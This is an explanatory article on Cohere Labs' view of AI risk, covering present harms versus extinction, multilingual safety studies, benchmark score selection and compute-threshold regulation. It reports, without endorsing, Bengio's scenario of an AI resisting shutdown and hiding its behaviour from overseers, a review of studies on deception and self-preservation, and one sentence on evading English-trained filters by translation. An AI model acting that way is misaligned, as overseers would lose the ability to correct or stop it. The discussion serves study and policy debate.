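# Cohere Labs on AI risk: present harms versus existential risk

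## The lab and what its leaders said about AI risk

Cohere Labs is the research lab of Cohere, a Toronto company that builds large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, and sells them mostly to businesses and governments. Former Google researchers founded the company in 2019. One of them, chief executive Aidan Gomez, co-wrote the paper at Google that introduced the transformer, the neural network design used in Cohere's products and those of its larger rivals. Sara Hooker joined from Google DeepMind in 2022 and led the lab until 2025.

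In 2023 both began to argue in public that the debate about AI risk focused too much on human extinction and too little on harm that AI systems were already causing. This put them at odds with the heads of several competing companies and with the Canadian researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best known in the field.

The lab was called Cohere For AI until 2025. Cohere's *U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023), a written submission to American senators, describes it as a non-profit that had started 15 open science projects and supported more than 25 papers over the previous year. It had also gathered a community of over 1,500 independent researchers in 107 countries. Its research covered model evaluation, interpretability and fairness. The community still takes applications, and the lab's recruiting page, *Open Science Community*, invites engineers, linguists, social scientists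 and "lifelong learners" as well as researchers. Much of the lab's effort has gone into languages that commercial models serve badly. Hooker says in BetaKit's *Ex-Cohere execs Sara Hooker and Sudip Roy unveil new AI startup* that the lab's Aya models brought language-model support to 55 new languages.

Calling the lab a "non-profit" can mislead, because it is part of the company. Hooker was Cohere's vice president of research while she ran it, and Cohere's chief AI officer now oversees it. Cohere also cited the lab's work to the senators as evidence that the company develops AI responsibly. Hooker therefore agreed with Gomez as a company insider, although the two gave quite different reasons.

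### Three kinds of risk

In this debate, existential risk is the risk that AI causes human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's future. Catastrophic risk is the risk of very large-scale harm, such as mass casualties, whether or not humanity survives. If someone used an AI model to help start a pandemic that killed fifty million people, the harm would be catastrophic but not existential. Present harm is harm that AI systems in use already cause or make likely, such as misinformation, discrimination, toxic output, or worse service for people who speak languages the systems handle poorly.

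People on both sides blur the line between the first two. The distinction matters because someone can think extinction very unlikely and still worry a good deal about an AI-assisted attack on a power grid. The best-known text in the dispute also blurs it somewhat. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a single sentence for researchers and executives to sign. It begins, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and then puts that risk next to pandemics and nuclear war, which most people fear as catastrophes and only a few as the end of the species. Hinton and Bengio signed, as did the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of Cohere's competitors.

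### The statements of 2023

Gomez's first widely reported remarks came a few weeks later in a Financial Times interview, which Mollman (2023) reported on 16 June in *Cohere CEO calls A.I. debates on human extinction ‘absurd’*. He criticized the open letter of March 2023 in which Elon Musk, Steve Wozniak and others asked for a six-month pause on systems more advanced than OpenAI's GPT-4. Gomez called the pause "not plausibly implementable". He also thought the scenario behind it, a takeover by a superintelligent artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system with human-level ability across the board), was exceptionally improbable. He said that spending "all of our time" on whether such a takeover would wipe out humanity was "an absurd use of our time and the public's mind space".

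Gomez then named the risks he considered real. He worried that anyone could now flood social media with accounts that readers could not tell from human ones. He thought this was dangerous because people take on opinions through repeated exposure and tend to follow what looks like a consensus, which a feed full of agreeing bots can create. He wanted the big platforms to verify that users are human so that readers could filter out the rest. He also worried about people taking medical advice from chatbots without a doctor's oversight, since chatbots make things up. He saw "real room for regulation" in both areas.

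In the interview, Gomez made a claim about the probability of a takeover by a superintelligence, so he was not disagreeing only about how to divide attention among risks. But that claim has little bearing on other catastrophic risks. His leading example of a real risk was also partly a forecast. Anyone could observe in June 2023 that bot farms had become cheap, but he was predicting that they would shift what voters believed in the coming American presidential election, though this was a much nearer-term prediction than extinction.

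Hooker spoke ten days later, on 26 June, on a panel at The Logic Summit, a business conference in Toronto. In *Cohere for AI head urges ‘a more serious discussion’ on AI risk*, Brownell (2023) reports that she did not sign the extinction statement because it was short enough for someone to recite in full during a panel. She wanted her field to have "a more serious discussion", and said researchers had to get better at explaining AI's present risks and promise so that policymakers had something to work with. Otherwise, she said, the result would be "one-paragraph statements that are read on stages all over the world", which she did not think was the kind of policymaking anyone needed.

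This objection concerns the statement's form and its effect on policy. Hooker agreed with another panellist, Shelby Austin of the Toronto company Arteria AI, that nobody needed to lie awake over "evil robots with red eyes", and Brownell counts both among those who saw too much focus on the apocalypse. But in the report Hooker neither estimates the probability of extinction nor rules it out. In the statement's defence, it names no mechanism or remedy, so people who disagree about mechanisms and remedies can all sign it, and a longer text would probably have lost some of the names that made this one news. The drawback, as Hooker pointed out, is that a legislator who reads it learns that many experts are worried but not what to do about it. She made the positive case at more length in 2024, in an interview with the Carnegie Council, an ethics institute in New York, and in an essay on rules that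 single out models by the amount of computation used to train them.

Cohere sent its own position to the US Senate on 22 October 2023. It was writing for the innovation session of the AI Insight Forum, a series of meetings that Senator Chuck Schumer convened to prepare senators for AI legislation. Cohere acknowledged "significant risks", which it listed as bias, fairness, reliability, toxicity, privacy and security. It wrote that time and resources spent "stoking existential fear of AI" had been a distraction, and "one might argue a convenient distraction for incumbents", from risks much like those that social media had already brought. In a footnote, the company more carefully objected to conversations "overwhelmingly centering on" existential risk, which would allow some conversation about it.

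The word "incumbents" brings in something that neither Gomez in June nor Hooker had said: that talk of extinction serves somebody's commercial interest. Cohere did not spell out how. The rest of the document suggests a mechanism, which is that frightened legislators write heavy rules, and heavy rules cost a young company proportionately more than they cost a giant. The company warned of "regulatory capture", where an industry's established firms bend regulation in their own favour, and of a "'Big Tech' oligopoly". It asked for:

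- government purchasing from newer AI companies, and tax credits for businesses that buy from them
- rules specific to each sector, based on how a system performs and proportional to a company's scale
- public money for research on "imminent" risks, and larger programmes of the sort its lab already ran
- standard tests of accuracy, robustness, fairness and efficiency, with a possible role for regulators "eventually"

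Nearly every item on that list would have helped Cohere. The argument may still be right, but if the large companies are suspect because they gained from fear of extinction, Cohere is suspect too, because a smaller competitor gained from calming that fear. Cohere was not asking to operate without limits, though. It had signed the voluntary safety commitments that the White House negotiated with AI companies and the Canadian government's voluntary code, and said that no other developer of language models had signed both.

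Gomez made his sharpest comments a month later, in a letter to staff that was not meant for the public. OpenAI's board had fired the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November, and the company took him back five days later. Some board members had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out by evidence and calculation how to do the most good. Many of its members regard AI as a threat to human survival. Bloomberg's *AI Startup Cohere’s CEO Slams Effective Altruism in Wake of OpenAI Drama* (2023) quotes the letter, which Gomez wrote on 22 November. He complained of the movement's "self righteousness" and argued that people who believe themselves uniquely qualified to save humanity become willing to take "extreme actions towards that end". Cohere, he wrote, was not "distracted by fantastic stories about doomsdays and terminators". He also criticised rivals for accepting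 investment from cloud computing companies that came with conditions.

In *Cohere CEO Aidan Gomez slams effective altruism in wake of OpenAI scandal*, Brownell (2023) reports that a Cohere spokesperson confirmed the letter was genuine and that OpenAI denied any of its directors were effective altruists. The letter is weak as an argument about AI risk because it is about the character of the people who worry, and they could be as self-righteous as Gomez thought and still be right about the danger. He may have had a fair point that a board convinced it is guarding the species might make rash decisions, but that is a question about governance, not about how likely extinction is.

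By the end of 2023, the lab and the company took similar positions but argued for them differently. Hooker talked about the quality of evidence and what policymakers could use, while the company talked about competition. Gomez, when speaking for himself, turned to ridicule. Quoting "absurd" or "terminators" as the view of Cohere Labs misattributes his remarks.

### New leaders, and Gomez in 2026

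Hooker announced in the summer of 2025 that she was leaving and stayed through September. She then started Adaption Labs with Sudip Roy, Cohere's former senior director of inference (running trained models), to build efficient AI systems that can keep learning after their initial training. Her statements about risk since leaving have been her own rather than the lab's.

Her successor is Marzieh Fadaee, a research scientist who had worked under her at the lab since early 2023. Fadaee described the lab's purpose as open science and fundamental research questions, in posts quoted in BetaKit's *Marzieh Fadaee promoted to head of Cohere Labs*. Joelle Pineau, who previously ran Meta's fundamental AI research lab, joined Cohere in August 2025 as its first chief AI officer. The Logic, a Canadian business news site, reported that she would oversee the lab along with the company's research and products.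 Neither Fadaee nor Pineau appears to have taken a public position on existential risk since starting in these roles. Pineau came closest when she said she preferred practical productivity gains to chasing dates for AGI, a statement that Decoder.ca, a Canadian technology site, picked up from a TechCrunch report. But her statement concerns what Cohere should build, and it would be a stretch to infer a view about danger from it.

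In June 2026, Gomez joined government leaders and other executives at the G7 summit, just after a sudden restriction on access to Anthropic's models had surprised many of their users outside the United States. In *Cohere CEO on G7 leaders’ choice*, Gomez (2026) argued that the danger for most countries lay in "renting" AI from a handful of providers, any of which could cut them off because of a policy change or political dispute. He proposed that governments check whether they control the model, the data and the ability to keep running if a supplier withdraws. The risks he listed for foreign models included misinformation, poor performance in the national language, and being "misaligned" with a nation's values. Safety researchers mostly use "misaligned" for an AI system that pursues goals its developers did not intend, whereas Gomez used it for a system built by foreign developers. The article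 does not mention extinction. It does mention that Cohere's business is selling models that governments can run on their own machines.

In September, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic said that people in the industry feared AI would kill everyone. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that AI development had to slow down. He asked the US government to loosen antitrust law, which stops competitors from colluding, so that AI companies could work together on safety. Altman said he agreed that the most advanced AI should be developed at a more moderate pace.

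Gomez answered on 13 September with a long essay on the company's site, *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*. "I do not downplay the risks", he wrote, and he named one that had been missing from his June 2023 list. Models that find the weak points in a company's own software can find them in anyone else's, he argued, and "cyber offense is getting cheaper faster than defenses are getting better". He also worried about failures in banks, telecommunications networks and defence ministries, so his concerns now included catastrophic risks. He wrote that AI needed guardrails and that the only dispute was over who would write them. He accused the largest companies of using fear to form a cartel.

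His main precedent is the credit rating industry. By his account, the US Securities and Exchange Commission officially recognized three rating firms in 1975 without publishing how others could qualify. Bond issuers paid the firms that rated their bonds, and those firms gave subprime mortgage securities their top rating before the 2008 crash. The comparison fits a system in which companies pay the approved evaluators who assess them, but it fits Amodei's request less well. In L'Écho de Laval's *Les entreprises ne devraient pas s'autoréguler sur la sécurité en IA* (2026), a French-language wire story, Amodei suggests that companies cooperate voluntarily on standards while governments draw up regulation, which falls short of dictating terms to the world. Gomez could answer that interim standards tend to become permanent, and that whoever writes the first draft has most of the influence.

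He repeated the point on 15 September at an investment summit in Toronto. He said the risks were real, but that a "small group of companies in Silicon Valley" should not be in charge of making AI safe (The Canadian Press, *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says*, 2026).

Gomez wrote in the essay that the need for guardrails "is not the dispute and never has been." That is accurate for regulation in general, which he had seen room for in 2023, but less accurate for extinction, because he had disputed the danger itself and called the stories about it fantastical. He does not seem to have changed his mind about extinction. The same week, he "challenged doomsday predictions" again at ALL IN, a Canadian AI conference, according to *AI companies need to show their work* (Kervin, 2026).

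## The argument for putting present harms first, and the reply

In 2023, Hooker objected that the extinction statement gave policymakers nothing they could use. In a Carnegie Council podcast interview published on 31 July 2024, *Responsible AI & the Ethical Trade-offs of Large Models, with Sara Hooker*, she offered a way to choose between risks.

Hooker argues that researchers, money and political attention are limited, so effort spent on one risk is unavailable for another. To decide between risks, she asks, "what is a viable threat model?" A threat model is a step-by-step account of who could cause a harm, by what means, and what they would still lack. As she uses the idea, a risk loses priority when important steps are missing.

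She thought such an account already existed for misinformation, her main worry, and for lack of representation and lack of access. A model that writes like a person is not a high risk in isolation, she said, but it becomes one on social platforms where nobody can trace who produced what and people believe what their friends pass on. Watermarking, which hides a signal in a model's output to identify it, might catch a teenager who fakes a photo of someone they know, but it would not stop an organised campaign because the signal is easy to remove. All the steps in this account of misinformation were possible in 2024.

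Problems of representation and access can harm people without an attacker. Hooker said that models served only English and Chinese well, and that a model trained only on American data would probably do badly in Kenya or India, even in English. People who use such a model get worse or more harmful answers. Biorisk, the risk that AI helps someone cause serious biological harm, met her test much less well.

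Hooker said that people concerned about existential risk were doing "important work" and that society should have "coverage for all risks". She compared existential risk to earthquakes, which deserve a research field, but a smaller one than biology or medicine. She complained that existential risk had "dominated the conversation" and said that "maybe we are placing too many resources there". She gave no figure for the share of resources it receives or should receive.

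The earthquake comparison shows that a society can take a rare disaster seriously without assigning most of its scientists to it. But seismologists can estimate how often large earthquakes happen from a long record of past ones, and nobody has a record of AI takeovers. Cities on fault lines also spend heavily on stronger buildings, which they have to do before an earthquake, so a small research field can go together with large precautions.

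Her test has a further limit, because a complete threat model establishes that a harm can happen, but not how large it is. Misinformation, Hooker's leading example, has a clear mechanism but an uncertain size. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, concluded that AI-written content can change people's beliefs as effectively as human writing in experiments. It also found that real-world use of AI for manipulation was documented but not yet widespread. A risk with a gap in its mechanism could still turn out to be larger than misinformation.

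### Safety outside English

Cohere Labs' best evidence concerns language. For *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) paid native speakers of eight languages to write prompts that might draw a harmful answer from a chatbot. The writers labelled each prompt as a global or a local harm. People anywhere would recognise a global harm, such as a request for help with suicide, but recognising a local harm takes cultural or historical knowledge. One Filipino prompt asks why the Badjao should not be educated. An outsider could take this for a clumsy question about schooling, without knowing that the Badjao are an indigenous group that the Philippine education system has left out.

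The result was 7,419 prompts, about a third of them local. The team took 100 prompts per language, had one of Cohere's models write variations, collected two answers to each, and had OpenAI's GPT-4 choose the better one. They mixed these examples with general training material, so that safety examples made up 15% of the mix. They then trained a small version of the lab's Aya 23 model in two stages. The first stage trained the model to imitate the preferred answers. The second, direct preference optimization, made the preferred answers more likely and the rejected ones less likely, relative to the model's starting point.

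They then tested the model in six of the languages. Harmful answers fell by 54.7%, as judged by GPT-4, which also rated the new model's answers to ordinary requests as better 71% of the time. So a model could be made safer in several languages without becoming less useful. On the native speakers' original prompts, the improvement was uneven, at 79% in Arabic, 72% in Hindi and only 32% in French, where local harms increased.

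Native speakers who reviewed a sample judged 56.7% of the original model's answers to these prompts harmful, and still judged 30.5% harmful after training. GPT-4's figures were 30.8% and 14.4%. Aakanksha and colleagues describe the agreement between the reviewers and GPT-4 as high, and both do show a large fall, but GPT-4 flagged only about half as many answers as the reviewers did.

The researchers also found, unexpectedly, that training on local examples alone reduced global harms by 77.8%, compared with 66.2% for training on global examples alone. They could not fully explain this result, which comes from one small model. If the result holds up, work on local harms is useful well beyond the communities concerned.

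Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025) reviewed nearly 300 papers from the main computational linguistics conferences and their workshops for *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, a survey by Cohere Labs and Brown University. They discarded the 28% that were not about safety. Among the rest, they counted six English-only papers and one other from 2020, and 118 English-only papers and 35 others from 2024. Half of the English-only papers did not name the language they studied.

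The authors call this a widening gap, which is true of the absolute numbers. English-only work fell as a share of the total, from six papers in seven to about 77%, although the early counts are too small to say much about a trend. The survey also covers only papers with "safe" or "safety" in the abstract, so it will miss some research on toxicity and bias. But the authors chose these conferences because they expected them to be more linguistically diverse than the big machine learning conferences, so the imbalance elsewhere may be greater.

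Yong and colleagues also showed how an average can hide a failure. In published safety scores they examined, Vicuna, an early open chatbot, averaged 69 out of 100 across ten languages but scored 18 in Bengali. A company that looked only at the average might release the model in Bangladesh. Of 24 leading models with published technical reports, 20 supported many languages, but developers described safety training and testing in those languages for only five.

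*Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) argues that existing multilingual tests mostly check whether a model refuses a harmful request, and so miss cases where it goes along with a user's dangerous premise. The paper also describes how users can get past filters built mainly for English by translating a harmful request into a language with little training data. Anyone who wants a model to refuse to help with a weapon needs it to refuse in every language it understands, so some of the work that Hooker wanted for the sake of fairness also protects against catastrophic misuse.

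### Choosing the best score

The lab's other contribution examines whether published scores mean what they appear to mean. Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Companies advertise their place on its leaderboard. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), including Hooker and Fadaee, examined two million of these contests, involving 243 models.

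The Arena converts votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a standard method for ranking players who have not all played each other. Each AI model gets a strength, β, and the chance that A beats B is 1/(1 + e^(β_B − β_A)). The estimate of β is noisy because the number of votes is finite. If a company enters several versions in private and publishes only the best result, the published score will on average be too high, because the best result partly reflects luck.

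Singh and colleagues found that Meta had tested 27 private versions before it released its Llama 4 models, and that Google had tested ten over about three months. They saw no private tests by academic labs. To check whether testing several versions can raise a score, they entered the same Cohere model twice under different names. The two entries scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Two different versions scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. In a simulation, choosing the best of 20 versions added about 50 points.

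They also found that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the Arena's data, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, had together received less than 30%. When the team raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, the model's win rate rose from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, an automated test that imitates the Arena.

LMArena's operators disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. They estimated that private testing adds about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said that this gain shrinks towards zero as new visitors vote on the released model. They pointed out that the margins of error on 1052 and 1069 overlap. They wrote that any company could test privately under a policy public since March 2024, and that Cohere itself had tested nine unreleased models in 2025. They added that ArenaHard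 uses 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge, so gains there may not carry over to the real leaderboard.

The overlapping margins of error do show that the 17-point difference could be chance, but a company that may pick its best result exploits chance. The argument about new votes is stronger, although a high score attracts the most publicity on launch day, before those votes arrive. The two estimates of the gain differ partly because they cover different cases. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical criticism of the simulation, considers identical submissions, where only luck varies. Real versions also differ in quality, and LMArena argues that helping a developer find its best one is part of a benchmark's job.

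The programmer Simon Willison, who has no model on the leaderboard, wrote on 30 April 2025 that LMArena's first response did not address the point he found most interesting, that companies could pick their best score and hide the rest. LMArena later promised that if a company had tested more than ten versions at once, it would mark the scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes came in.

Cohere had something to gain from the criticism. Singh and colleagues disclose that they began the investigation because the Arena seemed to show the lab's models to visitors less often than commercial ones. Singh's co-authors included researchers at Princeton, Stanford and other institutions, and their main statistical point does not depend on anyone's motives.

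None of these studies tests existential risk. They support wider coverage and more careful measurement, and someone who fears extinction could accept all their results. They might even find *The Leaderboard Illusion* more useful than Hooker's allies do, because a developer could test several versions of a model for dangerous abilities and publish only the most reassuring result.

### Why extinction might deserve special treatment

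Three weeks before Hooker's interview appeared, Yoshua Bengio published *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, a long reply to people who doubted the danger. He starts from the fact that companies are trying to build AI more capable than people, while nobody knows how to make sure it would behave as its developers intend. He thinks this puts the burden of proof on whoever says there is nothing to worry about. Outcomes as bad as extinction need special attention, he writes, "if only to make sure that their probability is infinitesimal". He also says that threats to democracy and human rights deserve much more attention than they get.

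Extinction differs from other harms because no one would be left to correct the mistake or learn from it. When a hiring system discriminates, a court can order compensation and the developer can fix the system. The remedy often comes late, and some victims never receive it, but society does learn from the case. Safety rules for aircraft and medicines developed largely in this way.

Bengio also argues that laws, regulators and treaties take years and sometimes decades to set up, and that nobody knows when human-level AI will arrive, so waiting for a clear demonstration could mean starting too late. The *International AI Safety Report*, which he chairs, describes a dilemma in which governments may lock in measures that do not work if they act early, but may leave people exposed if they wait for conclusive evidence. Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people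 cannot regain it, or can do so only with extreme sacrifice. Bengio and colleagues say that managing this risk could take "substantial advance preparation".

Hooker's test favours risks whose steps people can already observe. Bengio would answer that the past is a poor guide to a new kind of system. He recalls that before ChatGPT, most AI researchers, himself included, expected that level of ability to be decades away. No one could have observed a takeover by a machine that did not exist yet, so the lack of past cases shows very little about future machines.

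Taken alone, that reasoning would justify fear of almost anything new, so people who hold this view also need a mechanism. In the one Bengio offers, an AI system with the goal of staying in operation would have a reason to stop people from switching it off, and might seek control over them to do so. It could acquire that goal as a side effect of some innocent task, or a person could give it the goal. To act on the goal, according to Bengio and colleagues, the system would need to be able to hide its behaviour from overseers, carry out long plans and survive attempts to shut it down, and it would need enough access to do damage. In February 2026 they judged that existing systems could not do this but were improving in the relevant areas. Experts disagreed widely about how likely this scenario was, and the report's list of evidence gaps includes a lack of detailed threat modelling.

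This is a partial threat model. Hooker could fairly say that her criticism still applied a year and a half later, and Bengio could fairly reply that the missing parts are abilities that companies are spending heavily to build.

The report's scope would probably have annoyed her. The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, but the 2026 edition left them out to focus on risks at the frontier of AI's abilities. Its writers explain that uncertainty is greatest there and that other bodies, including a United Nations panel, cover the broader concerns. Cohere was one of the companies that reviewed the text.

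A more recent review offers some support for both sides. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) graded 19 studies of eight traits that might lead to loss of control, such as deception and self-preservation. Half of its authors have ties to the Future of Life Institute, the group behind the 2023 letter that asked for a pause, but the overall grade was only "weakly plausible". That grade describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of loss of control. Most of the experiments were artificial, and none gave strong grounds for expecting the same behaviour in ordinary use.

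The models in those studies dated from mid-2025 or earlier. Uuk and colleagues add that some of the most dangerous abilities may be impossible to test realistically without creating the danger, which would keep the evidence weak even if the threat were real. They therefore want regulators to keep investing in tests, but without "diverting resources from risks with stronger evidentiary foundations", a concern Hooker shares.

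### Expected harm: an invented example

One way to compare a certain harm with an unlikely disaster is to multiply the number of people affected by the probability. Suppose that AI systems are certain to harm 1 million people over the next ten years, and that there is also a 0.1% chance that they will do the same harm to 1 billion people in that time. These numbers are invented. The expected harm is:

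- certain harm: 1 × 1,000,000 = 1,000,000 people
- unlikely harm: 0.001 × 1,000,000,000 = 1,000,000 people

Suppose a present harm is certain to affect 1 million people, and a future harm has a 0.1% chance of affecting 1 billion. The expected number of people affected is the same. If the true chance is 1%, the expected future harm is ten times as large as the present one, and if it is 0.01%, it is a tenth as large. A tenfold error can also reverse a ranking. A government that believed the chance was 0.3% would put the future harm first, because the expected number affected would be 3 million. If the true chance were 0.03%, that number would be 300,000, and the government should have put the present harm first.

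In the Carnegie Council interview, Hooker asked what probability anyone should attach to long-term risks. If nobody can tell a 0.01% risk from a 1% risk, there is no basis for confidently ranking the future harm either above or below present harms.

In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, Bengio proposes handling the uncertainty by averaging the possible probabilities, for instance by polling experts. This tends to favour the future harm. Someone who thinks 0.01% and 1% equally likely should use the average, about 0.5%, which gives an expected harm of 5 million people, nearly all of it from the high estimate. The method is sound if the high estimate is reasonable, but it also gives the most influence to whoever proposes the highest number.

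Critics sometimes call this Pascal's wager, after the argument that even a tiny chance of infinite loss should outweigh everything else. Bengio replies that the probabilities are not tiny and the losses need not be infinite. He cites a December 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance of extinction-level harm. At 5%, existential risk would clearly outweigh present harms in the comparison above. But he accepts that such polls alone are not enough to decide policy.

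The example also leaves out that extinction, beyond harming more people, would remove every later generation and any chance of recovery. People who give weight to that will not treat the two sides as equal. But a large risk is not automatically the best place to spend money. If a budget could spare half of the million people from the certain harm, the same money would have to cut the chance of the larger disaster from 0.1% to 0.05% to do as much good. A regulator can count the people it has spared from a faulty system, but nobody has a reliable way to tell whether a safety programme has halved a risk of one in a thousand.

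## Can future dangers be measured well enough to guide policy?

Nobody can directly measure the chance of an AI catastrophe, so lawmakers have looked for a measurable quantity that should rise with the danger. They usually choose training compute, the total amount of arithmetic used to train a model. Its unit is the FLOP, one operation on decimal numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. A compute threshold is a rule that places extra duties on models trained with more than a set number of FLOP.

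In October 2023, a US executive order required developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP to notify the government, report how they protected the models from theft, and share the results of tests in which people had tried to make them misbehave. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at a tenth of that, 10^25 FLOP, and requires developers of models above it to assess and reduce large-scale risks and report serious incidents. The new US administration revoked the executive order in January 2025, while the EU threshold was unchanged as of April 2026. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that both rules relied on figures that developers reported themselves.

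A common estimate of training compute is 6 × parameters × training tokens. Parameters are the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. The 6 is there because each parameter takes part in roughly two operations to process a token and four more to work out the adjustment. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

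That is below both thresholds. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on the same text would use 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the European threshold of 10^25 but below the American threshold of 10^26. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) puts the computing cost at about $7 million for 10^25 FLOP and $70 million for 10^26.

### Hooker's case against compute thresholds

In her July 2024 essay *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker called the existing thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Much of her case rests on the progress of small models. On a public leaderboard for downloadable models, the average of the best daily scores among those with up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. The lab's Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily beat BLOOM, an older model with 176 billion.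 Hooker attributed this progress to better data and training methods, such as distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a larger one.

However, she compares models by their number of parameters, while compute thresholds are set in FLOP. By the formula above, training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, while training one with 180 billion parameters on half a trillion tokens takes 5.4 × 10^23. So a small model that beats a large one may have used more compute. The broader trend is still real, and Heim and Koessler accept that reaching a given level of ability takes less compute every year.

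Hooker also objected that the count of training compute stops too early. After training, a developer can have a model write out its reasoning before it answers, generate many answers and keep the best, or look things up in a database. These methods add little or nothing to the count. Research that both sides cite suggests that improvements made after the main training run can help a model as much as training it with 5 to 20 times the compute would.

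A regulator who sets a threshold also needs to know roughly where dangerous abilities begin, and Hooker argued that researchers are bad at predicting this. Their "scaling laws" describe how a model's errors in predicting text shrink as compute grows, but a small improvement in predicting text does not reliably show whether the model can do a particular task. Code writing has improved fairly steadily over ten orders of magnitude of compute, while other abilities have improved erratically. Neither the American nor the European rules explained why the threshold should be 10^26 or 10^25 rather than some other number.

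Finally, she pointed out that no model in use in July 2024 had crossed the American threshold and that only a handful would cross the European one. The thresholds therefore did nothing about toxic or biased output from the models people were using.

Cohere Labs turned the essay into a primer for policymakers, *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), which compares compute to electrical wattage. The same wattage is more dangerous in a dangling live wire than in a refrigerator, just as a model that summarises patients' notes is more dangerous than a similar one that searches historical documents. The primer also concedes that setting thresholds above existing models is "sensible" if the goal is to address potential future risks. Since that was largely the goal, the concession weakens Hooker's complaint about current models and leaves an argument about priorities.

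Her alternative was to rank models every year on an index of several measures and audit the top 5 to 10%. The cutoff would then change with the technology, and some models already in use would always be closely examined.

If developers release 200 models in a year and a regulator audits the top 5%, it audits ten. If all 200 are harmless, those ten audits are unnecessary, and if 40 are dangerous, at least 30 dangerous models go unaudited. Hooker saw the predictable number of audits as an advantage because it would give new government safety institutes steady practice. She compared her proposal to the EU's poverty line, which is 60% of median income and rises as incomes rise. But the share of people below that line can change, and could in principle reach zero, while the share of models in the top 5% is fixed. A regulator can therefore use the percentile to decide which models to examine first,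 but not how many need examining.

An index has practical problems too. Someone has to score every model before ranking them, and a developer cannot know before training whether its model will land in the top group. Scores can also be misleading. Hooker suggested adding a ranking based on open-ended answers and cited Chatbot Arena, whose weaknesses she helped to expose a year later in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. Her proposal did not obviously favour Cohere, since an annual percentile cutoff could well have covered the company's best models at a time when no model met the American threshold.

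### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, agreed with more of this than their disagreement with Hooker suggests. They call compute "only a crude proxy for model capabilities and an even cruder proxy" for large-scale risk. Compute correlates only loosely with a model's errors, as do errors with its abilities and abilities with risk.

Heim and Koessler defend training compute as an initial filter. A developer can estimate it before training starts, the calculation costs almost nothing, and a cloud company can check the figure without seeing the model. Tests for dangerous abilities are much more informative about risk, but they are expensive and come late. Heim and Koessler would therefore use compute to choose which models to test, and the test results to decide which safeguards to require. Separate rules would cover bias in hiring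 or education, regardless of how much compute a model used. They thought the American order and the AI Act mostly worked this way already, and complained that Hooker had not represented them accurately. An opinion piece from the same year, Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, adds that testing every new model without a filter would ruin many startups, which is a problem for critics who worry about the dominance of big companies.

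This is a good answer to the objection that FLOP do not measure danger, but a weaker one to the objection about small models, because a dangerous model that the filter misses is never tested. Heim and Koessler expected compute to become a worse guide to risk only gradually.

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that did better on hard problems the longer it reasoned. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, examined how this could affect compute thresholds. Ord's rule of thumb is that a tenfold increase in the compute used for inference (running the model) improves performance about as much as increasing training compute by 0.7 orders of magnitude. By this rule, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP and given 10,000 times the usual inference compute would gain the equivalent of 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 orders of magnitude of training compute. It would perform like a model trained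 with nearly 10^27 FLOP while staying below both thresholds.

Ord cautioned that extra inference helps most on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming, and that many of the methods available then stopped helping beyond a certain point. Whoever runs the model also has to pay for the extra computing every time. But a rule that counted inference would be much harder to enforce, because it would have to regulate how people use a model as well as the model itself. Hooker made the basic objection before o1 existed, and it has held up better than any of her others.

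Her complaint that the thresholds caught almost nothing aged badly. By April 2025 about 30 publicly available models had crossed 10^25 FLOP and two had crossed 10^26, according to Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*. They forecast the totals for the end of 2028 from past growth in computing and from the way developers had divided it among models of different sizes:

| Threshold | Models above it, median forecast | 90% range |
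|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 165 | 103–306 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 81 | 45–148 |

Regulators may soon have too many models to examine. Kumar and Manning also tried a moving threshold, set at a tenth of the largest training run so far. It covered a median of 14 to 16 models a year, with little change from year to year. That supports Hooker's advice to use a relative threshold, although this one is still based only on compute.

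### What California and New York chose

California and New York kept a fixed compute threshold. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have the heaviest duties, such as publishing a frontier safety framework (a policy on how the company will identify and limit severe risks). New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same compute and revenue thresholds, according to *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) by the law firm Cooley.

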